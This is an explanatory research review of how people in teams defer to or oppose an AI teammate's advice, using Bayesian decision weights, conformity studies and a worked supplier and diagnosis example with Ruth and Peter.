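# Deference and opposition toward AI teammates in team decisions

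## What deference, opposition and power mean when an AI joins a team

An AI teammate is an AI system that takes part in a group's work or discussion as a member, sometimes with a vote. People in the same group can treat it differently. Suppose Ruth, Peter and an AI teammate must choose between two suppliers for a machine part. Ruth and Peter both lean towards supplier B, but the AI recommends supplier A and gives reasons. Ruth immediately drops her view and argues for A. Peter still prefers B, and adds that a program should have no say in where the money goes. The group's choice now depends on Ruth's and Peter's attitudes towards the AI as well as on what the group knows about the suppliers.

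The scene doesn't show who is making a mistake. Ruth may be right to move and Peter may be stubborn if the AI has a good record with suppliers, but the opposite may be true if its record is poor. Judging influence as "too much" or "too little" requires a standard and a clear idea of what kind of group this is.

### Teammate, adviser and facilitator

*Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the team researcher Salas's older definition of a team as two or more individuals who share goals, have assigned roles and depend on one another. Human-AI teaming extends this to people and AI agents who coordinate their actions towards a shared goal. The review also lists differences between AI and human members: an AI places less social and emotional burden on its colleagues, may stay compliant in a conflict, and cannot carry full responsibility for a decision.

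Much of what researchers know about reactions to AI comes from a simpler arrangement, in which an AI adviser makes suggestions to one person, who makes the final decision. *Competent but Rigid* (2023) contrasts this common arrangement with an AI that joins a group decision as an equal, in this case on a committee that ranks essays. It used a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person operates some or all of what participants take to be an AI. A facilitator, unlike an adviser or a teammate, runs the discussion, for instance by inviting quiet members to speak, and takes no position on the choice. This report counts a devil's advocate, which argues against the view the group favours, as a team member because its arguments bear on the choice.

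What a study can show depends on this distinction. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, read 86 papers on human-AI teaming in full and recorded who worked with whom. In one paper, endoscopists reviewed videos of lesions with and without AI support, which is evidence about how a clinician takes advice. In another, physicians and nurses worked in simulated four-person intensive-care teams with an AI agent, so the researchers could observe whether people spoke up to one another. Both papers are about human-AI teams, but only the intensive-care study bears directly on what happens between colleagues. Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output. That detail matters for Ruth and Peter because rejecting a recommendation in private is easier than rejecting one that a colleague has just endorsed.

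### Weighing advice by its accuracy

Deference means giving an AI's view more weight than its accuracy warrants, up to copying it. Opposition means giving it less weight than its accuracy warrants, up to voting against the AI or denying it a say. So it is not an error in itself to follow an accurate AI or ignore an inaccurate one.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, provides the standard for judging deference and opposition. Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on it in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*. Sixty participants played an assistant physician deciding whether a patient had appendicitis or sigmoid diverticulitis. They saw one symptom and one to three diagnoses from human or AI clinicians. The researchers told participants that each symptom and each clinician indicated the correct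 disease 66.7% of the time, and that the clinicians had independent information.

The two diseases are equally likely at the start, so the odds of appendicitis begin at 1 to 1. Each item that points to appendicitis multiplies those odds by 0.667/0.333, or 2, and each item that points to the alternative halves them. If *a* items favour appendicitis and *b* favour the alternative, the odds of appendicitis are 2 to the power (*a* − *b*). A surplus of one item for appendicitis therefore gives odds of 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. A surplus of two gives 80%, and a surplus of three gives 89%. The calculation is the same whether a diagnosis came from a person or an AI.

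A decision weight expresses how far a person departs from this rule. It can be written simply as an exponent, so that a diagnosis with weight *w* multiplies the odds by 2 to the power *w*. At *w* = 1, a single diagnosis moves the person from 50% to 67%, as Bayes' theorem prescribes. A person who gives an AI's diagnosis a weight of 2 moves to 80%, which is deference. A weight of 0.5 moves them only to about 59%, which is opposition, and at a weight of zero the diagnosis has no effect.

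By the same arithmetic, an AI that is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds by 4, as much as two agreeing colleagues who are each right two times in three. A person who sides with such an AI against one of those colleagues is weighing the evidence correctly. This calculation assumes that the opinions are independent and that each member's accuracy is known. If the AI and a colleague have read the same delivery statistics, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent opinions. Outside the laboratory, nobody tells the team how accurate each member is, and accuracy varies from question to question. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering quiz questions with AI teammates. The AI outperformed the humans by more than 20 percentage points on 45% of the questions, and the humans had an advantage of that size on 11%, so a single overall accuracy figure would have misled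 a team on many questions.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Many studies count errors instead of estimating weights. Over-reliance is following AI advice that is wrong. If supplier B was the better choice, Ruth over-relied when she switched to A. Under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. If A was better, Peter under-relied when he stayed with B. *AI, Take the Wheel* reports under-reliance in a team with more than one AI. The under-reliance rate rose to 64.5% when one AI agreed with a person's wrong answer and another gave the correct one.

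Researchers measure over-reliance on AI in different ways. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies, ten of which judged only the final answer. That method counts people as over-reliant if they were already wrong and then agreed with wrong advice, even though the advice may not have changed their answer. Another ten used a stricter method from Schemmer and colleagues, which looks only at cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this method and defines over-reliance as switching from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. Rates from the two methods are not comparable, and the stricter method requires participants to commit to an answer before they see the advice.

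A count of over-reliance does not prove deference either. Suppose Ruth is right 60% of the time on questions with two options, the AI is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and she has no other way to tell which of them is right. When they disagree, the AI is right in about 73% of cases (0.32 out of 0.44). Her best policy is to follow the AI every time, so she will over-rely in the remaining 27%, when the AI is wrong. A researcher would have to show that she had some way of spotting the bad advice and did not use it, or that she trusted the AI more than its record justified, to call that deference.

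### Following the evidence and fitting in

Ruth's switch has at least two possible explanations. She may think the AI probably knows better, or she may not want to hold things up. Social psychologists call the first informational influence, where people change their view because they treat others' views as evidence about the right answer. The second is normative influence, where people change their view to fit in, beyond what the evidence justifies. The distinction comes from Deutsch and Gerard. *Fatigued individuals show increased conformity in virtual meetings* restates their definitions as accepting what another person says "as evidence of reality" and conforming to another's positive expectations.

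Informational and normative conformity are hard to tell apart because both produce the same visible change of mind. Mahmoodi, Nili and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct neurocomputational mechanisms support informational and socially normative conformity*, used reciprocity to separate them. Their 60 participants estimated where a dot had appeared on a screen, rated their confidence and then saw a partner's estimate. The participant and the partner alternated between trials in who could revise. The researchers had simulated every partner, making some yield to the participant's estimates and others barely move. A partner's willingness to yield is not evidence of how well that partner locates dots, so a participant who yields in return is responding to a social norm.

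Participants revised more when they were less confident, whether they believed the partner was a person or a computer. They reciprocated influence, revising more after the partner had been influenced by them on the previous trial, only when they believed the partner was human. The estimated effect was 0.17 for partners believed to be human and 0.01, indistinguishable from zero, for computer partners. This is clear evidence that low confidence can lead people to revise without reciprocity, though the study involved only pairs and the partner never spoke. People may reciprocate more with an AI that argues, thanks them and remembers what they said.

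Zhong and colleagues define normative influence as the extra weight a person gives one source over another when both are equally accurate. The measure is precise, but it also captures other reasons for favoring one source, such as a private doubt that the AI is as accurate as the instructions claim. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes earlier findings on conformity to non-human agents as mixed. Normative pressure from these agents is usually weaker than from people and grows when a robot looks or behaves more like a human.

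In a mixed group, pressure can also come from other people. Once Ruth has endorsed supplier A, Peter is under pressure from a colleague as well as the AI. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that participants were less willing to adopt a view from a partner they judged to be an AI, and more willing to adopt a view close to the group norm.

### Where power comes from and how to measure it

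Classic theories of social power name five bases. Expert power rests on the belief that someone knows more. Legitimate power rests on an accepted right to decide, such as a chair's. Reward power is the ability to give people what they want, and coercive power is the ability to punish them. Referent power comes from being someone others like or want to resemble. An AI teammate most plausibly has expert power. It would mostly have to get the other kinds from people, such as a manager who demands a written explanation whenever staff overrule it.

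*Expert Power Dynamics in Human–Robot Team Decision-Making* (2026) describes a direct test of expert power. Two cadets rank items for surviving in a desert, first alone and then together, while either a human or a humanoid robot advises them as the expert. Comparing the two advisers shows whether the robot has as much authority as a human with the same script. The bases of power are easy to confuse in practice. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant who follows a senior physician, perhaps because of the physician's knowledge, seniority or both.

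Studies also measure power in different ways, as formal power (usually votes), actual influence (how far a member's view changes the outcome) or share of the talk. These can differ sharply. For example, Ruth, Peter and the AI might each have one vote in a majority decision between two suppliers. If Ruth always copies the AI, the AI's choice always wins and Peter's vote never matters. If Ruth instead judges for herself and Peter always votes against the AI, Peter's and the AI's votes cancel out and Ruth decides every time. Formal power is equal in both cases, but one person's stance towards the AI determines how much influence the other person has.

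Talk is the easiest of the three to record and the hardest to interpret. *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (2026) compared teams of three people with teams of two people and an AI. Words were divided less evenly among members in the teams with an AI, but turns were not. The paper links this to earlier work in which AI teammates produced nearly four times as many words as human ones. A long-winded AI can make a team look unequal by word count without changing which human has the most say in the decision.

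### From individual stance to team harm

The concern about deference and opposition in teams rests on three claims. The first is that people in the same team differ in how much weight they give the AI. The second is that this difference creates a power imbalance among the humans, meaning that some have more influence over the team's decision than differences in knowledge justify. The third is that the imbalance harms teamwork, for instance by lowering cohesion, decision quality or psychological safety (members' belief that they can speak up without punishment or embarrassment).

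An experiment that pairs each person with an AI can show that people differ in how they respond to it, but not that influence has shifted among humans, which requires teams with at least two people and some record of whose view prevailed. Showing that an imbalance of influence harms teamwork also requires comparing teams with more and less imbalance, ideally where the researchers caused the difference.

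The chain could also fail or run in reverse. Lou and colleagues suggest that AI agents can flatten authority structures and redistribute expertise, which would reduce an imbalance between senior and junior members. The imbalance may also exist before an AI joins the team. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) used legitimate and reward power to create a three-to-one imbalance, then studied how an AI's intervention affected it. If seniority shapes how people treat the AI, a simple correlation between stance and influence cannot show which came first.

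### What kinds of team researchers have studied

Reviews show that little of this research involves groups like Ruth and Peter's. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) classified 54 experiments from 53 papers by how team members depended on one another, divided roles, led and communicated. Five types of team had at least three studies each.

| Type of team | Members | How they work | Studies |
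|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | One person, one AI | The AI contributes first, the person decides | 18 |
| Ad hoc dependency | Three or more | Different roles, shared leadership | 11 |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | One person, one AI | Different roles, back and forth, one leads | 6 |
| Paired equanimity | One person, one AI | Same role, shared leadership | 4 |
| Group equanimity | Three or more | Same role, shared leadership | 3 |

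The last type is closest to a group that decides together. In one of its three studies, three or four people and an AI each answered a quiz question alone, shared their answers and then tried to reach a consensus. Of all the papers, 34 paired one person with one AI. Hughes and Habli found no experiment in which people and AI intentionally held opposing views and had to negotiate. But they searched only for papers with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, so they missed research on group decisions that used other terms.

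The audit by Shi and colleagues searched more broadly and found 27 pairs of one human and one AI and 23 teams of several people. They picked their 86 papers for variety, so these counts don't show how common each arrangement is in the field. Vocabulary separates the two poorly, since 14 of the 27 pairs were described with team-level terms such as "teamwork" or "coordination". A reader who searches for evidence on teams will therefore find many studies that contain no relation between humans.

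Even studies with several people present have seldom focused on influence among them. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 empirical studies from 2015 to 2025. Performance was the most frequent topic, followed by trust, explainability and transparency, decision-making, and team processes. Trust in an AI and team performance are both relevant to the chain, but a study can measure both without recording whether Ruth's opinion came to count for more than Peter's.

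## How much weight people give to an AI teammate, and how widely they differ

The first claim in the chain is that people in the same team give an AI different amounts of weight. To test it, researchers have to measure how much each person changes their judgment in response to an AI's view, separately from how much they change it in response to a colleague's view or their own evidence. Zhong and colleagues measured this in two experiments with their diagnosis task. The symptom and every clinician, human or AI, were equally accurate in the first experiment, while accuracy varied in the second.

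### Splitting a judgement into weights

The method comes from *Social Influences in Sequential Decision Making* (Schöbel, Rieskamp and Huber, 2016), which studied only advice from humans. In the first experiment, students guessed which of two urns someone had picked. They knew the colour of one ball drawn from it (private information) and which urn earlier players had guessed (public information). If two earlier players guessed the same urn, it can make sense to follow them even when one's own ball suggests the other urn. The second experiment set the same problem in a hospital, where a symptom replaced the ball and colleagues' diagnoses replaced the guesses. Zhong and colleagues used the hospital version and added AI clinicians.

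Taking the natural logarithm of the odds turns the doubling and halving under Bayes' theorem into addition and subtraction, so each item for appendicitis adds ln 2, about 0.69, and each item against subtracts the same amount. The items can then go into groups by source, with a weight in front of each group:

log-odds of appendicitis = bias + 0.69 × (*w*<sub>P</sub> × *P* + *w*<sub>H</sub> × *H* + *w*<sub>AI</sub> × *M*)

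*P* is +1 if the symptom points to appendicitis and −1 if it points to the alternative, sigmoid diverticulitis. *H* is the number of human diagnoses of appendicitis minus the number of human diagnoses of diverticulitis, and *M* is the same difference for the AI clinicians. The bias is how far a person leans towards one disease before seeing any evidence. A person who follows Bayes' theorem has a bias of 0 and all three weights equal to 1. Log-odds of *L* correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e<sup>−*L*</sup>).

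Participants chose a disease and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. Someone who chose diverticulitis with 60% confidence was giving appendicitis 40%. The 52 scenarios mixed human and AI advisers in different ways, so a regression could separate the effect of each source on confidence. It also gave each participant their own weights, to estimate both the average weight and how much people varied around it. Participants earned 2 pence for a correct diagnosis and 3 more if their confidence was within five points of the right probability.

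### The average person trusts their own evidence most

On average, people gave their own evidence, the symptom, a weight of 1.41, which was more than it warranted. They gave a human's diagnosis a weight of 1.00, which matched its stated accuracy, and an AI's diagnosis a weight of 0.87. The estimated difference between human and AI advice was 0.14 (*p* = .007).

This is good evidence that people gave an AI less weight than a human of the same stated accuracy. The evidence of opposition is weaker because the 95% confidence interval for the AI weight runs from 0.67 to 1.07, so the average weight could still be the correct value of 1.

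The preference for humans was clearest when the evidence was evenly balanced. When one human agreed with the symptom and two AIs disagreed, participants sided with the symptom 69% of the time. When one AI agreed and two humans disagreed, they sided with it 57% of the time. The preference disappeared when two advisers backed the symptom and nobody opposed it. Participants then followed the symptom 89% of the time whether the advisers were human or AI, probably because the rate was already too high for a preference for humans to raise it much.

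Zhong and colleagues attribute the extra weight on human advice to normative influence and conclude that humans and AI have similar informational influence. The second conclusion rests on an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore. Confidence rose as the evidence grew stronger, and the researchers tested whether it rose at about the same rate when more of the advisers were human. They counted any difference within ±0.204 as equivalent, and the 90% confidence interval, −0.197 to 0.068, fell just inside that range. They had doubled the threshold to allow for the small sample, and the result would have failed at the original threshold of about ±0.102. They acknowledge that the test rules out a large difference but not a small or medium one.

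Participants may also have discounted AI advice because they saw several AI clinicians as a single entity. Someone who suspected, despite the instructions, that two AIs ran on the same software would be right to count their agreement as less than two opinions.

An adviser's job title may matter more than whether the adviser is human. Schöbel and colleagues told participants that a medical director and the assistant physicians were equally accurate, but participants still gave the director's diagnoses a weight of 1.12, against 0.85 for the assistants'. That gap of 0.27 is larger than the 0.14 gap between humans and AI, though the comparison is rough because Schöbel and colleagues forced the weights to add up to a fixed total.

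### The same evidence can put two teammates on opposite sides

The weight people gave the AI had a variance of 0.53 (a standard deviation of 0.73). This standard deviation is about five times the average difference between the weights given to human and AI advice, so the average is a poor guide to any particular team.

Suppose Ruth and Peter are assistant physicians. Their patient's symptom points to appendicitis, but an AI has diagnosed diverticulitis. Both give the symptom the average weight of 1.41, and neither has a bias. The table shows how confident a person would be in appendicitis at three AI weights. These figures are calculated from the published estimates, and the researchers did not report them.

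| Weight on the AI | Log-odds of appendicitis | Confidence in appendicitis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (one standard deviation below average) | 0.69 × (1.41 − 0.14) = 0.88 | 71% |
| 0.87 (average) | 0.69 × (1.41 − 0.87) = 0.37 | 59% |
| 1.60 (one standard deviation above average) | 0.69 × (1.41 − 1.60) = −0.13 | 47% |

Peter and Ruth see the same symptom and the same advice. If Peter gives the advice the low weight and Ruth gives it the high one, he diagnoses appendicitis and she diagnoses diverticulitis.

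The two pieces of evidence cancel out, so Bayes' theorem gives 50% and neither diagnosis is a mistake. But Peter is 21 points too confident, while Ruth is only 3 points off because her deference to the AI happens to offset the extra weight she gives the symptom. A person who defers to an AI can still reach a better judgement than a colleague who resists it.

The regression treats people's weights as normally distributed. If they are, about 43% of people would give the AI a weight above 1, and about 12% would give it a weight below zero, meaning they move away from whatever it recommends. The 12% may reflect the assumed shape of the distribution more than real contrarians. Still, a sample whose average weight is close to correct can include many people who defer to the AI or oppose it.

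Not all of this disagreement is about AI. People varied even more in the weight they gave the symptom, with a variance of 1.95. Ruth and Peter could therefore trust the AI equally and still disagree about the diagnosis. If both gave the AI the average weight, but one weighted the symptom one standard deviation below average and the other one standard deviation above, their confidence in appendicitis would be 36% and 79%. In a real team, Peter's refusal to follow the AI could look like hostility to it when the reason is his great faith in his own examination.

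The weight people gave to human advice also varied, with a variance of 0.71, so they differed at least as much over colleagues as over AI. People who gave more weight to one probably gave more weight to the other. The researchers did not report this correlation, but their test of the difference between the two weights implies it. The difference was 0.14 with a test statistic of 2.69, which gives a standard error of about 0.05. If the two weights were unrelated, it would be nearer 0.15. Much of the spread therefore seems to reflect how open people are to advice of any kind.

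Some of the variation between people may also reflect how they use a rating scale. Someone who rarely reports confidence above 60% will appear to give every source a low weight. Schöbel and colleagues found that such caution was common in an urn experiment, where average confidence was 74% when the correct probability was 89%. But general caution cannot explain why two people choose different diseases. If a person has no bias toward either disease, shrinking all three weights by the same proportion moves their confidence closer to 50% but not past it.

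### When advisers differ in accuracy

In Zhong and colleagues' second experiment, 50 participants worked through 72 scenarios in which the advisers' accuracy ranged from barely better than chance to 99%. Three advisers of one kind faced a single adviser of the other kind, and a bar chart showed each adviser's accuracy.

In one scenario, three AI clinicians, each 65% accurate, diagnosed diverticulitis, while a human clinician and the symptom, each 55% accurate, pointed to appendicitis. Each source's evidence is weighted by the natural logarithm of its accuracy divided by its error rate. Each AI therefore contributes ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62, towards diverticulitis, and the human and the symptom each contribute 0.20 towards appendicitis. The net weight is 1.46 in favour of diverticulitis, which corresponds to a probability of 81%.

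People fell far short of this standard. All three average weights were lower than in the first experiment, and the preference for human advice disappeared.

| Source | Weight when accuracy was equal (95% interval) | Variance | Weight when accuracy varied (95% interval) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | 1.41 (1.04 to 1.77) | 1.95 | 0.72 (0.36 to 1.08) | 1.55 |
| Human advice | 1.00 (0.78 to 1.24) | 0.71 | 0.30 (0.21 to 0.40) | 0.11 |
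| AI advice | 0.87 (0.67 to 1.07) | 0.53 | 0.30 (0.21 to 0.39) | 0.10 |

With these average weights and no bias, a person would give diverticulitis a probability of only 59% in the scenario above, instead of 81%. People clearly underweighted AI advice this time, since the whole confidence interval lies well below 1, but they underweighted human advice just as much. AI weights varied less in absolute terms but slightly more relative to the average. A person one standard deviation below average would give the AI almost no weight, and a person one standard deviation above would give it a weight of 0.62.

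Stronger evidence hardly changed what people did. They chose the more likely disease in 68% of cases both when its probability was 56% and when it was 99%. Their average confidence in it rose only from 62% to 68%. The overall relation between the strength of the evidence and confidence was not statistically significant (*p* = .08), so the researchers' claim that this experiment replicated informational influence is somewhat overstated.

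Participants did take accuracy into account, however. They followed the majority 75% of the time when its members were more accurate than the lone dissenter. When its members were less accurate, participants followed it only 31% of the time if it was made up of AIs and 32% if it was made up of humans. So people noticed which side had the better advisers, but they were much worse at judging how much better those advisers were.

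Zhong and colleagues suggest three reasons why people gave advice so much less weight, but they tested none of them. Weighing four advisers' accuracy against a head count may have overloaded people and made them cautious about everything. The accuracy figures may have drawn attention away from which advisers were human, which would explain why the preference for humans vanished. Memory may also have mattered, since participants in the first experiment read the accuracy figure once at the start, while those in the second saw new figures every time.

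Comparing the two experiments also doesn't show that displaying accuracy caused the discount. The second experiment had a different mix of advisers and a much wider range of evidence, which can lower the estimated weights by itself. When the correct probability is 99%, the log-odds are 4.6, but someone who reports 90% confidence has log-odds of only 2.2. The model's estimated weight is then about 0.48, though many people would call 90% a confident answer. In the first experiment the correct probability never went above 89%, so cautious ratings lowered the estimates less. But cautious ratings cannot explain why people chose the less likely disease in almost a third of the cases where the evidence against it was overwhelming.

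### What happened when another experiment disclosed the AI's accuracy

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, randomly choosing which of 377 US residents would learn an AI's accuracy. (DGP stands for data-generating process, here the way the AI arrives at its recommendations.) For each of 160 photographs of faces, participants estimated the probability that the person was over 21. They then saw the AI's prediction of which was more likely, over or under, and could revise their estimate. Half the participants learned that the AI was right about 76% of the time and how often it was right for each age group, while the rest learned nothing about its accuracy.

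This information made almost no difference. Both groups revised their estimates similarly and ended up about equally accurate. When asked afterwards, the informed group put the AI's accuracy at 68% on average and the uninformed group at 67%. Both were too low, even though the informed group had read the correct figures. Telling people how accurate one AI is therefore seems neither to make them discount its advice nor to stop them from doing so. Zhong and colleagues' participants had a harder task because the accuracy of several sources changed from case to case.

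The face experiment also supports the finding that people favor their own view. Kovach and colleagues fitted a log-odds model like the one above and found a weight of 0.51 on the AI and 0.78 on the participant's own first estimate. Participants were right on 62% of faces before the advice and 66% after it, but would have been right on 76% if they had copied the AI every time. Even after hearing the AI's advice, 91% of participants were less accurate than the AI.

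People again varied widely. Thirty-two of the 377 never changed an estimate, 302 changed some but fewer than half, and the remaining 43 changed at least half. The AI had often agreed with the estimates people kept, so keeping one did not always mean opposition.

### People may also follow different rules

Using a single decision weight means assuming that everyone combines evidence by adding log-odds and that people differ only in how much each source counts. Kovach and colleagues found that this describes many people badly. People who were almost certain moved most when the AI disagreed, whereas the model predicts that they would barely move. Participants who thought there was at most a 10% chance that a person was over 21, and then saw that the AI's answer was "over", raised their average estimate from 2.5% to 32%. With the fitted weights, the log-odds model predicts a rise to only about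 10%. People who leaned slightly against the AI's answer moved by only about 8 points.

A rule called weighted inertial updating fits better than the log-odds model. Under this rule, a person who already agrees with the recommendation keeps their estimate, and a person who disagrees moves part of the way towards 50%. With the fitted weight of 0.56 on the AI, an estimate of 2.5% rises to 29%, close to the observed result. The researchers estimated that the log-odds model best fitted about a third of participants, and a more flexible version of the inertial rule best fitted the other two-thirds.

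Two teammates can therefore differ in how they use advice as well as in how much they use. One may treat the AI's view as additional evidence, while the other considers only whether it contradicts what they already think. Zhong and colleagues could not tell these people apart, because their participants gave only one judgement, after they had seen everything and heard the advisers. The percentages for Ruth and Peter depend on the log-odds rule and could be quite different under another rule.

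### How large the effects are in other tasks

People also kept much of their own view in studies of financial decisions and forecasts. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), participants chose a pension portfolio, received an AI recommendation and could then revise their choice. On measures of portfolio risk, participants' final choices differed by about 28% to 40% as much as the AI recommendations did. Most participants moved toward the recommendation but not all the way.

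When a decision has only two options, a person can only keep their first choice or reverse it. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* describes a visual task in which advice came from another person or an algorithm. When the advice contradicted their first choice, participants reversed it 29.5% of the time, and they did so more often when that choice had been wrong.

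Experienced professionals can also misjudge how much weight to give an AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also made a separate mistake by treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, when both may be based on the same features of the scan.

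The preference for human over AI advice is much less consistent. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the ranking depends on the statistic used. The paper measures weight on a different scale, where 0 means keeping one's first forecast and 1 means adopting the recommendation. Across 69 participants, the fitted weight was 0.65 for a company's AI and 0.55 for both a personal AI and a human expert. But in the same rounds, participants moved an average of 38% of the way towards the company AI's advice, 41% towards the personal AI's and 44% towards the human expert's.

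*Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* reports that people took longer to accept advice from an algorithm than from a human, but agreed with both equally often. Kovach and colleagues also re-examined data from an earlier experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which identical advice was labeled as coming from either a human or an AI, and found that people made similar revisions under both labels. Together with Zhong and colleagues' results, these findings suggest that the average preference for humans is small and easily disappears. Problems in a team seem more likely to come from differences between individuals.

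### From separate judgements to a team

None of these experiments had people like Ruth and Peter work together. Zhong and colleagues' participants worked alone online and saw only their advisers' diagnoses, listed in a fictitious medical record. They couldn't ask the AI for its reasons or hear a colleague object. They were lay people pretending to be doctors, and they knew nothing about the advisers' rank. The results support the first claim in the chain, but they don't test the model's prediction that two such people would clash in a real team.

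Discussion could narrow or widen their differences. If Ruth explains why she trusts the AI, Peter may give it more weight, or he may hold his own view more firmly. Kovach and colleagues suggest that people who hear the same AI advice may not converge as Bayes' theorem would predict, because the advice confirms what some already believe and contradicts what others believe. They present this as theory, since each of their participants dealt with the AI alone.

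These experiments also measured each person on only one task, usually in one sitting. Someone who gave the AI a lot of weight might generally defer to AI, or might have felt unsure about appendicitis that day. In the face experiment, people gave the AI more weight if they thought it was accurate and less if they were confident in themselves, and both judgments can change with the topic. A team leader who saw Ruth follow an AI on one decision would therefore have little basis for predicting whether she will do so on the next.

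## Which people defer, which oppose, and in what circumstances

To explain why some people defer to an AI teammate while others oppose it, and whether they are likely to do the same next time, researchers have studied people's expertise and attitudes, how competent and warm the AI seems, and its rank. Few have compared how members of the same team respond to the same AI. Most tested people alone or recorded a single answer for the whole team, and several asked how people felt about the AI without checking whether the AI changed their decisions.

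### Expertise among people working alone

Experts can check an AI's advice against their own knowledge, so they should be harder to mislead. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 lay participants recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies. Each person worked alone and judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for instance by crediting the student's effort instead of just saying "good job". After a short training module, everyone judged 20 pieces of praise without AI and 20 in each of four AI conditions. The AI gave only its verdict in one condition, and added written reasons, highlighted passages, or both in the others. It was right on 16 of every 20.

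When people saw only the AI's verdict, lay participants were wrong on 75.5% of the items the AI got wrong, compared with 66.0% for tutors. Chen and colleagues call such errors over-reliance. Tutors under-relied more often; they were wrong on 20.6% of the items the AI got right, compared with 13.4% for lay participants. These rates are based only on final answers, so they need to be compared with results from the condition without AI.

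| Errors on | Tutors, no AI | Tutors, AI verdict | Lay participants, no AI | Lay participants, AI verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items the AI got wrong | 51.6% | 66.0% | 53.6% | 75.5% |
| Items the AI got right | 25.1% | 20.6% | 22.3% | 13.4% |

Wrong verdicts raised the error rate by about 14 points among tutors and 22 among lay participants. Right verdicts lowered it by about 5 and 9 points, respectively. So the AI seems to have swayed lay participants more, whether it was right or wrong. Chen and colleagues did not test these changes directly, and they found no significant difference between the groups in how much AI help improved accuracy overall (*p* = .34). The 9.5-point gap in over-reliance also amounts to less than half an answer per person, because each person saw only four wrong verdicts per condition.

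Both the lay participants and the tutors gave the AI too little weight on average, so it would be wrong to say that the lay participants deferred. They were right 71% of the time without the AI and 74% with its verdict, but could have reached 80% by copying it every time. The tutors were further from the right weight, and went from just under 70% to just over 70%. If the error rates in the table stayed the same, the tutors' caution would help only with an AI that was right less than about 57% of the time.

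It is also unclear whether expertise caused the difference. Without AI, the tutors were no more accurate than the lay participants, and they were much younger, with an average age of 22 against 39. Chen and colleagues suggest that tutors were sceptical of the AI or confident in their own expertise, but measured only accuracy, time and reliance. When the AI gave written reasons, the two groups' error rates on the items it got wrong no longer differed significantly (75.0% and 79.7%). The gap returned when the AI added highlighting to the reasons.

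Lay people, like experts, can resist good advice. The lay people in Kovach and colleagues' face experiment gave the AI too little weight, as did the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study.

### Expertise in quiz teams

*AI, Take the Wheel* studied nine real teams drawn from 23 experienced quiz players, each with up to three people and two AIs. On one type of question, the people agreed on an answer before they saw the AIs' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and then settled on a final answer. This order allows the stricter measure of over-reliance, which Chen and colleagues could not use.

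Teams rarely gave up a correct answer for an AI's wrong one (1.7% of the time) or missed a chance to adopt a correct AI answer (3.9% of chances). Some strong teams relied on AI too little and some weak teams relied on it too much, while middling teams balanced their reliance best. A team's skill at answering questions did not predict its skill at using AI. This is compatible with the pattern above because a strong team that ignores good advice can lose as many points as a weak team that follows bad advice.

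The pattern was similar on questions that players answered by buzzing in, where teams could mute an AI to stop it from answering on its own. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on throughout. The exception was a strong team that muted too aggressively.

This is the same direction as in the tutoring experiment, but the evidence is weak because the pattern rests on a few of nine teams. The weaker teams also had first pick of the AIs before each round, to make the games more even, so they may have followed their AIs more because they had chosen better ones. Nobody assigned teams to be strong or weak, so the pattern could also be due to something related to skill, such as how long the players had known each other.

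The unit of measurement matters even more for Ruth and Peter, because the researchers recorded the answer each team agreed on. A team that kept its answer could include one player who argued for the AI's suggestion and two who overruled that player. The study therefore does not show whether the best player in a team is the one who resists the AI. People in the same profession can also disagree, as the teachers in *Competent but Rigid* did over whether an AI should have a vote.

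### Trust and other attitudes

People who trust an AI more would presumably give its views more weight, and people who dislike algorithms would give them less. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) tested whether attitudes predict behaviour in a public goods game, in which each group member decides how much to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone. Some groups had a teammate labelled as an AI. Participants who reported more trust contributed more, as did those who felt more pressure to align with the group. In the groups with an AI-labelled teammate, participants with more algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms, contributed less.

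Participants answered the questions about trust after the game, so those whose group had cooperated well may have reported more trust as a result. Contributing to a pot is also different from accepting a teammate's judgement. A person could share money generously with a team that includes an AI and still ignore the AI's opinion on suppliers.

People may trust an AI teammate less than a human one in some ways but not in others. In *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, Georganta asked 127 people to imagine a new colleague who was either human or an AI. Affective (emotional) trust was lower for the AI. Cognitive trust, which rests on beliefs about competence and reliability, did not differ, and neither did trust behaviours. A person could therefore feel no bond with an AI and still take its advice, though responses to an imagined colleague are weak evidence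 of how people would act in a real team.

An AI can influence people even when they have little trust in it. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024), people rated an unhelpful AI as less trustworthy than a helpful one, but the unhelpful AI still influenced what they paid attention to, what they talked about and which words they used. A questionnaire would have identified these people as sceptics and missed this influence.

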